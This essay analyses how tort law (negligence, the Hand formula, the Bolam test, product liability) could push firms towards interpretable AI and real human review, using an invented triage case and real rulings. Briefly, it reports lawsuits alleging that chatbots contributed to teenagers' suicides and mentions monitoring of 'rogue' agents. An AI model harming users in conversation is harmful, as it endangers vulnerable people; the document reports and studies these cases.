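# Tort liability as a driver of explainability and human oversight in deployed AI

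## How could a lawsuit change the way an AI system is built?

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim damages. Tort law covers car crashes, botched operations and faulty appliances, and it also applies to artificial intelligence. A person harmed by an AI system can sue the developer (the firm that built it) or the deployer (the firm or professional that used it on others). Damages compensate the victim, and they may also change what firms do beforehand, because a firm that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. Lawyers call this effect deterrence, and some hope it will push firms towards AI systems that people can understand, with competent people in charge of them.

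In medicine, it is still unsettled who would pay when AI causes harm. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that in November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. An earlier AMA brief gave doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Tanner (2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, on a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI labs over who will be responsible for AI agents. Anderson thinks that, for now, the health system is.

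### A patient sent home

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a triage model, software that uses patients' symptoms, vital signs and records to score how urgently they need care. A woman of 50 comes in with jaw pain and nausea. The model gives her a low score, partly because her file contains an outdated diagnosis. The emergency doctor, who has eleven people waiting, glances at the score and sends her home. That night she has a heart attack and survives with permanent heart damage.

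A plaintiff's main claim is negligence, which is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) sets out what a US plaintiff must prove, and each point must be shown to be more than 50 percent likely. The defendant must have owed the plaintiff a duty of care. Defendants seldom contest this, because courts read the duty broadly as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. The defendant must also have breached the duty. The standard for a developer is the reasonably prudent AI modeller, who knows the commonly used techniques but need not have adopted cutting-edge research. Following industry standards is no defence if the whole industry lags behind, whereas courts usually judge doctors by the established customs of their profession.

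The claimant must then prove causation, which means showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach and was not too remote or unforeseeable a result of it. In the doctor's case, the first part depends on whether the patient would have stayed in hospital if the doctor had examined her properly. A developer might argue that the model behaved so unpredictably that it broke the chain of causation. Choi finds this argument weak because the developer released a volatile system without proper controls.

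Last, the claimant must have suffered damage. A hospital could use a dangerous model for years and owe nothing in negligence until someone is hurt. Courts also often reject claims for purely economic loss, which hardly matters to the heart patient but is a serious obstacle for someone denied a loan by an algorithm.

She could bring this claim against the doctor, the hospital and the developer. The doctor relied on the score without checking it. The hospital may have chosen a poor model, installed it badly or failed to monitor it, and it generally shares liability for its employees' negligence. The developer may have designed or tested the model carelessly. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same division for operating theatres, where the surgeon makes the final decision but liability may extend to the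 institution and the developer.

A person injured by an AI system might also bring a product liability claim against the developer. In principle, she would have to show only that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, not that any engineer was careless. In practice, US courts have reintroduced much of the reasoning used in negligence cases. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, call the doctrine a mix of stricter and more negligence-like standards. They add that courts have usually declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical device.

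A real case resembles the invented one. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to an Alabama clinic in 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic ran several tests and sent the measurements to a company called HeartWise, whose software marked each result "normal" or "abnormal" according to fixed protocols. His heart ultrasound came back normal. By his mother's account, a nurse practitioner told him, in effect, that he had a clean bill of health. He died less than three weeks later of an inherited heart condition.

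The Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* is more complicated than Bettelheim's summary, which says the developer escaped liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors. The negligence claim against HeartWise failed for several reasons. The complaint had not alleged negligent design, and the widow's experts did not testify to it. One of them blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old man through a programme built for people in their fifties. The court also saw the alleged errors as errors of medical care, under a malpractice statute that the widow conceded did not cover HeartWise. But it revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors on procedural grounds, as well as a fraud claim against HeartWise over how the company had described its programme. The surviving claim therefore gave HeartWise more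 reason to change that description than to change its software.

HeartWise's protocols were not a modern learned model, but that may matter less than it seems. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases, studied 51 decisions on physical injuries from AI and other software, and found that courts appear not to distinguish between the two.

### Understanding a model, explaining it, checking it

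What could the hospital or the developer have changed? "Make the AI explainable" is a common answer, and it covers some very different measures.

An interpretable model has a structure simple enough for a person to see how it reaches its output. A triage scorecard might add two points for age over 65 and three for a fast pulse, and send anyone with five or more points straight to a doctor. The doctor in the invented case could have seen at once that the card had no line for jaw pain. With an opaque model, people cannot follow how the input leads to the output. Size alone makes this hard, because no one can rework a large calculation by hand at the bedside. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes a hypothetical hospital whose AI tool scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, where nurses had previously relied on observation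 and a simpler risk calculator.

A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method, run after the opaque model has given its output, and leaves the model unchanged. Common methods such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input pushed a particular score up or down. For the heart patient, the screen might list "normal blood pressure" and "age under 55" as the main reasons for her low score. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) lists the known faults of such explanations: they describe only a small piece of a complex system, can be inaccurate or shift with small disturbances, and can give a false impression that a system is robust or free of bias. Different methods also give conflicting explanations, and data scientists have no reliable way to choose between them.

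A hospital can have human review with any sort of model, as long as someone checks the output and has the time, information and power to change it. The doctor with eleven people waiting had the power but not the time, so the review was nominal. The doctor was formally in charge but in practice approved what the system produced. Even an unhurried reviewer may defer too readily to a machine, a habit that Hashimoto and colleagues discuss as automation bias. An interpretable model can make review easier by giving the reviewer something to check, but the hospital still has to provide the reviewer.

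### What care costs, and what carelessness costs

All of these measures cost money, and negligence law does not demand every possible precaution. The best-known rule for drawing the line comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke adrift from a Manhattan pier, fetched up against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant, the bargee, had left the previous evening, so nobody noticed the leak, although tugs with pumps were close by. In the Second Circuit's *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

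B < P × L

or, in words, when the precaution costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The court held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, and left it to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

The missing precaution was a bargee on watch. Hand blamed the bargee's absence for the sinking, because a bargee on board could have called the tugs, but not for the barge breaking loose, because the men handling the lines would have ignored any protest. Similarly, a reviewer in a hospital would be of little use if nobody heeded their warnings.

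Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one economists now use under his name. The usual modern version is incremental, comparing the cost of some extra care with the extra harm it prevents. In an invented example for the triage model, a nurse who rechecks low scores costs the hospital $20 per patient and prevents a $1 million injury to one patient in 25,000. The expected harm she prevents (P × L) is $40 per patient, which exceeds her $20 cost (B), so the hospital ought to hire her.

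A hospital that looks only at its legal bills does a different sum:

expected liability = chance of harm × chance that the victim sues and wins × damages

If one victim in ten sues and wins the full $1 million, expected liability is $4 per patient. Spending $20 to avoid that $4 loses money, even though it would prevent $40 of harm. On these figures, the nurse pays for herself only if at least half of the victims win.

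There are good reasons to think that the middle term is often small. A victim may never learn that an algorithm was involved. Taking a complex system apart in court requires expensive experts, as O'Shaughnessy notes, and opacity can make fault harder to prove. Causation can sink a claim by itself. Say the nurse would catch only four in ten of the model's dangerous scores, and nothing shows which four. Each injured patient can then prove only a 40 percent chance that the nurse would have saved her, short of the "more than 50 percent" that ordinary negligence requires. Every one of them could lose, although the nurse was worth hiring. (Some US states soften this in malpractice cases by compensating for the lost chance.)

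Damages are also limited by what a firm can pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly calibrated tort system would significantly under-deter. But they also note that lawsuits are long and costly, so the threat of one can change a company's behaviour even if the case would end in a settlement. My example of a hospital that decides by formula leaves out these legal fees, which a real hospital would consider.

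### Three ways to respond, and how to recognise them

A firm that wants to cut its expected liability can try to make harm rarer, for example by replacing an opaque model with an interpretable one, so that staff can spot a bad score, or by paying for real human review. It can also reduce the victim's chance of winning through defensive documentation, which is records made mainly to protect the firm in a dispute. If a hospital spends $1 per patient on a form certifying that doctors used independent judgement, and the form halves a victim's chance of winning, expected liability falls from $4 to $2 per patient. The hospital gains $1 per patient without preventing any injuries, whereas the nurse would have left it $16 worse off.

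O'Shaughnessy reports an expectation that thorough records of model testing would help operators avoid liability under a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which never became law. A firm that needs such records may have to run the tests, which may reveal faults.

Each response should produce different evidence. If liability favours interpretable models, firms with more exposure to lawsuits should drop opaque models, or decline to buy them, more often than similar firms with less exposure. Adding a SHAP display to an existing model would not count. To assess human review, researchers could examine how long reviewers spend on a case, what they can see, how often they overrule the system and whether they are right to. A low rate of overruling proves little, since a good model needs few corrections. Planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch is a better test. Defensive documentation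 would mean more forms, disclaimers and sign-offs, with no change in the model, the staffing or the rate of injury.

A change in practice that looks like a response to tort liability may have entirely different causes. O'Shaughnessy describes US insurers that use simpler, more interpretable models in the parts of their business under closer scrutiny, and more complex ones for advertising or assigning claims adjusters. O'Shaughnessy attributes this to regulators, who in some states must approve how insurers set their rates, and to worries about reputation.

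Liability insurers also make it harder to tell whether tort law caused a design change. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, Tanner reports. If its insurer insisted on human review, tort would be an indirect cause, even without a court ruling. An insurer that charged careful and careless firms the same premium would instead weaken their incentive to take care. The effects of regulation and tort are also hard to separate, because courts treat a breach of safety rules as strong evidence of negligence, so a firm that follows a rule may fear the regulator, a lawsuit or both. To isolate the effect of tort, a researcher needs a change in liability that leaves the other pressures unchanged, such as one state capping damages while its neighbour does not.

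## When is it negligent to rely on a model nobody can explain?

No general rule of negligence forbids a doctor or a hospital from relying on an opaque model. Courts ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have relied on it in the same way. When the defendant is a professional, courts answer that question mostly by looking at customary practice in the profession, so a doctor's risk of liability for relying on AI depends largely on how other doctors use it.

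### Custom, and when courts reject it

The leading English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A hospital gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or manual restraint, and the convulsions injured him severely. Doctors at the time disagreed about those precautions, and the hospital won. Under the Bolam test, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. Such a rule makes verdicts more predictable and leaves less room for a judge's own biases, as Berz notes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026). But if custom decided everything, doctors would be safe using an outdated method and would risk liability whenever they tried a better one and it went wrong.

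The classic American case limiting custom as a defense to negligence is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by Learned Hand, who later wrote the Carroll Towing opinion. In March 1928 two tugs each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio that could have picked up the storm warnings, and most tug owners at the time did not supply one. Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. US courts have mostly not applied that reasoning to doctors.

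English courts placed a narrower limit on medical custom in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A child died after a doctor failed to intubate him. The House of Lords held that a professional opinion protects a doctor only if it has a logical and defensible basis, and found that the opinion in that case had one. Berz reports that judges have since used Bolitho to question doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology because serious harm was unlikely.

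Each side calls expert witnesses to help the judge determine what responsible radiologists think of a scan-reading model. Courts also rely on clinical guidelines, especially those of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS). According to Berz, a doctor who follows NICE guidance has strong evidence of reasonable practice unless the guidance is plainly flawed, while a doctor who departs from it needs to explain why. There may be no settled custom or guidance for a new AI tool, which leaves the experts more room to disagree.

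This gives some protection to defendants who rely on opaque models. If most hospitals use the same model, a hospital that adopts it can cite a responsible body of opinion, and the injured patient has to show that the shared practice has no logical basis.

### The case for a duty to prefer models people can understand

Hacker, Krestel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Explainable AI under contract and tort law* that negligence law favours explainable models, by which they meant both interpretable models and opaque ones with a post-hoc explanation. They drew mainly on German and US law. They knew of no court that had decided whether a doctor must use a machine-learning model, so their argument was a prediction about how courts should reason.

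The standard of care changes over time. A hospital need not replace its X-ray machine whenever a better one comes out, because the expense would ruin it, but its equipment must be acceptably accurate. As better products prove themselves, the minimum rises, and using a method that was once good enough becomes negligent.

On their account, a doctor may rely on a model if it performs significantly better than doctors working without it. Several independent studies and tests in real clinics must consistently show this advantage. High overall accuracy is not enough, because a tumour detector can have it and still miss too many tumours. It must also be plausible that the advantage holds for the particular patient.

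A doctor has a duty to use the model only if it also fits into the clinic's routine and its cost is reasonable for that provider. (A small practice that cannot afford the licence should refer the patient to one that has it.) Explanation matters to the routine because doctors have to be able to assess the model's advice critically, which is difficult if they cannot see the reasons for it. Hacker and colleagues therefore think that a doctor may sometimes use an opaque model but as a rule need not. They allow a possible exception for a future model with, say, a sensitivity above 0.95, meaning it finds more than 95 percent of the people who have the disease. Even then, the hospital would need a procedure for disagreements, such as a panel of specialists.

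Hacker and colleagues say that a hospital choosing between two models that perform equally well must take the explainable one. Its explanations help doctors notice false alarms and missed diagnoses, and the hospital loses no accuracy by choosing it.

If the explainable model is less accurate, the hospital has to weigh its extra errors against the errors that doctors will catch. The hospital should use the more accurate model unless doctors need an explanation to spot wrong answers, or would spot them much better with one than from general medical knowledge alone. Hacker and colleagues expect explanations to matter this much in many cases, since a doctor who disagrees with an opaque model often cannot tell whether it has failed or has detected something the doctor missed.

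They also want to prevent doctors from simply obeying the model. A doctor who has good professional reasons to think the model is wrong must overrule it, and is not negligent if the model later proves right. A doctor who follows a wrong output is negligent only if the reasons for doubt were obvious enough to a professional, for example because the patient was very unlike those in the training data. Under these rules, always following the model would not reliably protect doctors from liability, at least if juries see it the same way. Researchers have tested in experiments whether they do.

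Hacker and colleagues extend the argument beyond medicine to company directors who use a model to value a takeover target. The directors could usually overrule the model, because the "business judgment rule" gives them wide discretion over the decision, provided they informed themselves properly first. The model's most worrying errors would be false positives, because a bad merger is expensive.

The rule about equally good models is the most persuasive part of this, but it may be less effective in court than it appears. A hospital that had bought the opaque model could argue, under Bolam, that many responsible hospitals had done the same. And because "explainable" includes post-hoc explanation, the hospital could comply by adding a SHAP display to the model it already had, despite the known faults of such displays.

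### Does an understandable model have to be less accurate?

Hacker and colleagues tested the trade-off on a small problem, classifying text messages as spam or legitimate by their words alone. They trained seven kinds of model on about two thirds of a public set of 5,574 messages and tested them on the remaining 1,839, of which 247 were spam. A deep neural network was the most accurate, classifying 98.5 percent of the test messages correctly. A support vector machine, which draws a dividing line between the two classes, got 98.3 percent right, and logistic regression got 97.8 percent. Naive Bayes, which in effect counts telltale words, got 97.7 percent, slightly more than the 97.6 percent for a random forest, a more complex model that combines many decision trees. A single decision tree got 96.5 percent, and a method that compares each message with similar ones got 94.8 percent.

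A naive Bayes spam filter is easy to explain. The word "FREE" in capitals appeared 134 times in spam and once in a legitimate message, so a reader can see why the model treats it as a sign of spam. Hacker and colleagues concluded that a simple model can outperform a complex one. Their results support a more modest claim, because naive Bayes and the random forest differed by only about two messages in the test set, and the most opaque model still performed best. The problem was also very easy, since a program that labelled every message legitimate would have scored 87 percent. They had chosen it for its simplicity, and they cautioned that the trade-off between accuracy and explainability may be real for harder problems such as recognising images, where people most want an explanation.

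Later work gives firmer support for tabular data, meaning data arranged in rows and columns. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compared seven interpretable models with seven commonly used ones on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. The interpretable models add up a separate curve for each input, so a person can inspect the effect of age or blood pressure on its own. A triage model that works from recorded symptoms and vital signs uses tabular data, so a hospital should not assume that it must buy an opaque one. Opaque networks still perform better on scans and free text.

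Neither experiment measured how many of a model's mistakes a person would catch, although the legal argument depends on it.

### Choosing between two triage models

An invented example shows how much that figure matters. A hospital can buy an opaque triage model that errs in 4 percent of cases or an interpretable one that errs in 5 percent. Doctors review every score. The errors that reach patients are

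errors left = error rate × (1 − share of errors that reviewers catch)

The doctors using the opaque model have little information with which to check its output, and they catch 10 percent of the errors. With the interpretable model they might catch 40 percent, or only 20 percent if they are rushed or find the display confusing.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 patients | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
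| Opaque | 400 | 10% | 360 (3.6%) |
| Interpretable, good review | 500 | 40% | 300 (3.0%) |
| Interpretable, weak review | 500 | 20% | 400 (4.0%) |

With good review by doctors, the interpretable model harms 60 fewer patients per 10,000 than the opaque model, even though it is less accurate. If review is weak, it harms 40 more, and the opaque model is the careful choice. The two models harm the same number of patients when doctors catch 28 percent of the interpretable model's errors.

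The hospital might also be able to help its doctors catch more of the opaque model's errors, perhaps by giving them more time and a quick independent test. If they caught 25 percent, 300 errors would remain, the same number as with the interpretable model under good review. The cost of each option would then also matter under the Hand formula.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but sending home a patient who is having a heart attack is far worse than keeping a healthy one overnight. It also assumes that doctors never overrule a correct score. The interpretable model scores 9,500 of the 10,000 patients correctly, and if seeing its reasons led doctors to wrongly overrule 60 of those scores, the advantage of good review would disappear.

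A readable model does not necessarily improve review. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who could see the workings of a simple model predicted its output better, but they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The participants were amateurs, so the result may not apply to doctors reading a triage score. Still, a hospital cannot infer the 40 percent from the model's interpretability. It would have to plant errors and count how many its own staff found.

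### Errors that no user could have caught

For some systems, reviewers may catch almost none of the errors, whatever the hospital does. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) distinguishes AI that copies a human ability from AI that tries to exceed one. A car's vision system, for example, has to recognise buses and crosswalks, and anyone can see when it gets one wrong. But many medical, financial and security tools are valuable because they find patterns that people cannot. If doctors could reliably second-guess such a tool, they would have much less use for it.

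A doctor whose software suggests a rare disease she had not considered may have no principled way to decide whether to believe it. It usually becomes clear later whether a diagnosis was right, but often only because the patient has been injured. With a personalised treatment, even an injury may not show whether the choice was wrong, because nobody can know how the patient would have done on a different one.

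Negligence law makes people liable only for harm they could have avoided by taking more care. Selbst argues that if the decision to use the tool was reasonable, a court cannot fairly blame the doctor for missing an error that no human could have detected. The court would have to hold users liable for all such errors, which is strict liability, or for none. Selbst thinks courts are unlikely to choose strict liability. AI might then reduce injuries but leave those who are still injured with no one to sue in negligence.

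Selbst calls these errors functionally unforeseeable, though they are foreseeable in the ordinary legal sense, since misdiagnosis is the kind of harm one expects from a diagnostic tool and the patient is the obvious victim. Selbst compares a famous move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished experts, but it was still a move in the game the program was built to play. The difficulty with AI is that a user may know that some errors will happen but have no idea which outputs are wrong.

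Interpretability helps reviewers catch a model's errors, but only those that clash with what experts already know. Selbst describes a model built to predict deaths from pneumonia, which had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and get urgent treatment, but acting on it could have killed someone. Researchers noticed the pattern because they had built the model to be interpretable, and a doctor who saw it and did nothing could be negligent. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, doctors would not have known how to interpret it.

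The standard of care may rise as users gain experience with a model. Selbst cites a study of a sepsis detector at Duke's hospitals in which staff gradually developed a feel for the tool, and courts could build such knowledge into the standard. But Selbst warns that corporate secrecy and the speed at which AI changes may keep the law from catching up without legislation.

The objection is stronger as a point about compensation, which is Selbst's main concern, than about deterrence. It concerns a doctor using a system that somebody else has already bought. The hospital chooses between the two triage models before that, and it can choose carelessly even if no doctor could have caught the resulting error. Selbst accepts that the decision to adopt an AI tool can itself be unreasonable.

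### What a user needs to know, and when

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that foreseeability and other traditional tort doctrines are flexible enough to handle black-box AI. Berz gives a more detailed answer for medicine in England, asking what a doctor needs to know before using a tool and about each result.

Before deployment, users should be able to find out what the tool is for, where its training data came from and where it performs badly, which Berz calls pre-deployment transparency. Once the tool is in use, a doctor should be able to understand in clinical terms why it made a particular recommendation, which Berz calls post-deployment interpretability. A score such as "malignancy risk: 0.72" would not be enough on its own. A better screen would also show the features behind the estimate, such as the lesion's size and growth rate, along with the uncertainty and a warning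 if the patient falls outside the range of the training data. The warning partly answers Selbst's objection, because a doctor can act on it without understanding the pattern the model found.

Even experts misread bare numbers. Berz gives the example of a group of women in which 1 percent have breast cancer, and a test that detects 90 percent of cancers but is also positive for 9 percent of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of them test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. A woman who tests positive therefore has about a 9 percent chance of having cancer, but a doctor who ignores how rare the disease is might tell her 90 percent.

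Berz argues that a model's better average record does not by itself oblige anyone to use it or follow its advice. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor with a particular patient, and good averages can hide poor results for minorities or people with rare conditions. A duty arises only when regulators have approved the tool, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and doctors have information on both points. A doctor who then ignores the tool must give a reason more specific than vague unease, such as that the patient refused or differs too much from the people the tool was designed for.

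Doctors who follow an endorsed tool are well protected from liability, but not completely. English courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and do not require the defendant to have foreseen exactly how it would happen. A defendant might still escape liability if the kind of misdiagnosis was unknown when the tool was new. Berz thinks the doctor may have to check the result by conventional means when the possible harm is grave and the system gives no intelligible reason for its result.

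This is probably the best reply to Selbst. The doctor needs to know only that some scores are wrong, not which ones, and that an independent check is available. The woman with jaw pain needed an electrocardiogram and a blood test, regardless of why the model gave her a low score. The reply works less well where conventional tests cannot confirm what the tool finds, which is the situation that worries Selbst most.

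Berz's test would also do little to make hospitals buy interpretable models, because Berz accepts SHAP, LIME and highlighted regions on a scan as possible ways to meet the second requirement. These additions can even increase a doctor's exposure to liability. If the highlighted region does not fit the suspected diagnosis and the doctor fails to investigate, the patient can use the display as evidence. A cautious hospital might prefer to go without the display, although Berz also argues that courts may draw inferences against a defendant who leaves gaps in the evidence.

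### The UK Taskforce's answer

The most prominent defence of the existing law is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding legal statement on unintentional harm. The Taskforce published it on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs it. The Law Gazette reported that Vos hoped the statement would bring certainty to "an area where few cases have reached the courts".

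According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's position is that English courts can deal with AI by extending existing principles case by case, as they have with earlier technologies. A professional must still act as a reasonable body of the profession would, and Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says that this standard, known as the Bolam test, "still applies" in clinical negligence.

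The Taskforce says professionals should understand an AI system sufficiently before using it to serve others. It considers failing to investigate a new or untested system properly likely to be a breach of duty, and failing to oversee a system's outputs likely to be negligent. "Sufficiently" does not rule out opaque models. A radiologist could know which patients a developer tested a model on, how often it errs and where it does badly, and still not know how it reached its result on a particular scan. That knowledge is closer to what Berz wants before deployment than to what Berz wants afterwards.

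The Taskforce also offers a partial alternative to Selbst's choice between strict liability and none, by considering who besides the doctor might be liable. In A&O Shearman's account, the developer of a scan-reading tool may owe the patient a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. An NHS trust could be liable for a fault in a third party's diagnostic tool even if it had taken every reasonable step, because it owes patients a duty it cannot delegate. The trust could then seek a contribution from the developer. This liability would give the trust good reason to reduce errors, but no particular reason to do so by using an interpretable model.

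The Taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose actions usually do not break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm. But Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports that the Taskforce accepts that a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others build products, will always be somewhat unpredictable, so some of its output will be unforeseeable. A&O Shearman adds that the Taskforce acknowledges courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous agents unless tort law develops further.

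The Taskforce thinks professionals may also be negligent for failing to use AI, as when a radiologist does not use a system that could have detected a cancer. A&O Shearman expects such liability only where the choice of tool could make a major difference to the outcome. Hacker and colleagues would normally also require that the radiologist be able to question the system's advice, and Berz would require an intelligible reason for that advice. If courts left those conditions out, fear of a negligence claim could lead hospitals to buy the most accurate model available, however opaque.

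## Can an AI system be a defective product because it is opaque?

A patient who brings a product liability claim over a bad triage score has to show that the model was defective, not that its developer was careless. Whether opacity could be the defect depends on the kind of defect the patient alleges and, in the US, on whether the law treats the model as a product.

### Manufacturing, warning and design

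A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's design, as when one bottle in a million leaves the factory cracked. Software rarely fails this way, because every customer gets the same copy. The model that scored the woman with jaw pain was the one the developer had trained, tested and sold, even if the developer never meant it to underrate her symptoms. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill still in committee, would count even "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design.

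A product has a warning defect when its maker omits reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. If the developer knew that its model performed poorly for women with unusual heart symptoms and did not disclose this, the patient would have a strong claim. A claim that the developer failed to warn of the opacity itself would be weak, because any doctor can see that the screen gives no reasons, and makers generally need not warn about obvious dangers. The developer could also address such a claim by adding a paragraph to the manual, without changing the model.

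Interpretability matters most in claims about design defects. The usual starting point is the Third Restatement of Torts on products liability (1998), in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, set out how courts should decide these cases. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and if leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. This test is close to Hand's formula, but it applies to a product's design rather than a person's conduct.

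Not every state requires claimants to show an alternative design. Courts in Florida and California also let them argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, rely partly on this argument in their case against OpenAI. The consumer test gives developers little reason to make models interpretable, though, because most people expect a product such as a phone to be safe but do not expect to be able to explain how it works.

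### Could the developer have sold an interpretable model instead?

Under the Third Restatement, the heart patient's lawyers would have to show that a workable alternative existed when the developer sold the opaque model, without unacceptable expense or loss of performance. They have a fair chance if the model does triage from recorded symptoms and vital signs, because Kruschel and colleagues found that interpretable models need not do worse on tabular data. They would have almost no chance with a chatbot, because nobody knows how to build an interpretable model with similar abilities. Law360's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defence side, lists feasible alternative design, injury and causation among the traditional principles that still limit claims over chatbots.

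The alternative must also be safer overall, not just for the person suing. In the earlier example of two triage models, the interpretable one harmed fewer patients per 10,000 than the opaque one (300 against 360) only if doctors reviewed its scores well. So the patient's case depends on how well doctors review scores in hospitals the developer does not run. The developer will argue that it sold only the software and is not responsible for how hospitals staff the review.

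Causation is even harder to prove. Suppose the interpretable model would have scored 160 of those 360 patients correctly, which their lawyers can prove by running it on the old records. It would also have misjudged the other 200, but doctors who could read its reasons would have caught 40 percent of those errors, sparing 80 patients. Nobody can say which 80, so all 200 lose their claims, for the same reason as the patients whom the rechecking nurse might have saved.

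On these figures, the patients who win do so because the interpretable model would have given them a better score. The developer is not liable for the 80 whom readability itself would have saved. The interpretable model would also have harmed 180 people who were unharmed under the opaque one, so the net gain is only 60. Evidence about a particular patient can change the odds. For example, the woman with jaw pain might persuade a jury that any doctor would have noticed that a scorecard had no line for her main symptom.

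Her lawyers could propose something more modest, such as a log of each patient's data, the model version and the score. A log does not protect the patient whose score it records, so it could have protected her only if earlier entries would have revealed the fault and the developer would have fixed it in time. Logs may be more useful for AI agents, which act in many steps that someone could interrupt. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, recommended preserving agents' written reasoning so that people can track what the agents do (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

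A human checkpoint is a better candidate. The developer could write the software so that no low score takes effect until a nurse confirms it. This checkpoint is plainly a feature of the product, costs little to program, and works with an opaque model. But the developer cannot make the nurse check the score before confirming it. If the hospital gives her ten seconds per patient, the developer will argue that she would have clicked "confirm" anyway, so the checkpoint would have prevented nothing. The claimant would need evidence of how nurses perform with such a checkpoint, preferably from tests with planted errors.

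### Product or service?

All of this assumes that the model is a product. If it is a service, the claimant has to sue in negligence and prove carelessness. US product liability developed around physical objects, and the Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property. It also includes other things, such as electricity, when they are distributed and used in a way similar enough to tangible personal property.

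The usual reasons for holding manufacturers strictly liable also apply to AI developers. A developer sells the same model to thousands of customers, controls its risks far better than they do, and can spread the cost of injuries through its prices. But much software delivers information, and courts have refused to treat words, ideas and images as products. Claimants who blamed killings or suicides on video games or on Dungeons & Dragons lost for that reason.

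The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a federal court in Florida issued in May 2025. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, killed himself after long conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service, relying on what McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) call the prevailing theory that software is not a product.

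Judge Anne Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. She applied the same distinction as a Florida trial court that had held in 2022 that Lyft's app was a product. The plaintiff in that case, whom a Lyft driver had hit, alleged that the app distracted drivers, a defect unrelated to any ideas the app conveyed. The design choices Garcia attacked included not confirming users' ages, giving users no way to exclude indecent content, and giving characters human mannerisms.

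Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she took Garcia's allegations as true and did not decide whether the app was defective. The court refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the question. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that intermediate wins like this one may give claimants false hope. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* gives the ruling more weight, as a sign that courts are extending to chatbots the approach they developed for social media, which looks at how a platform functions.

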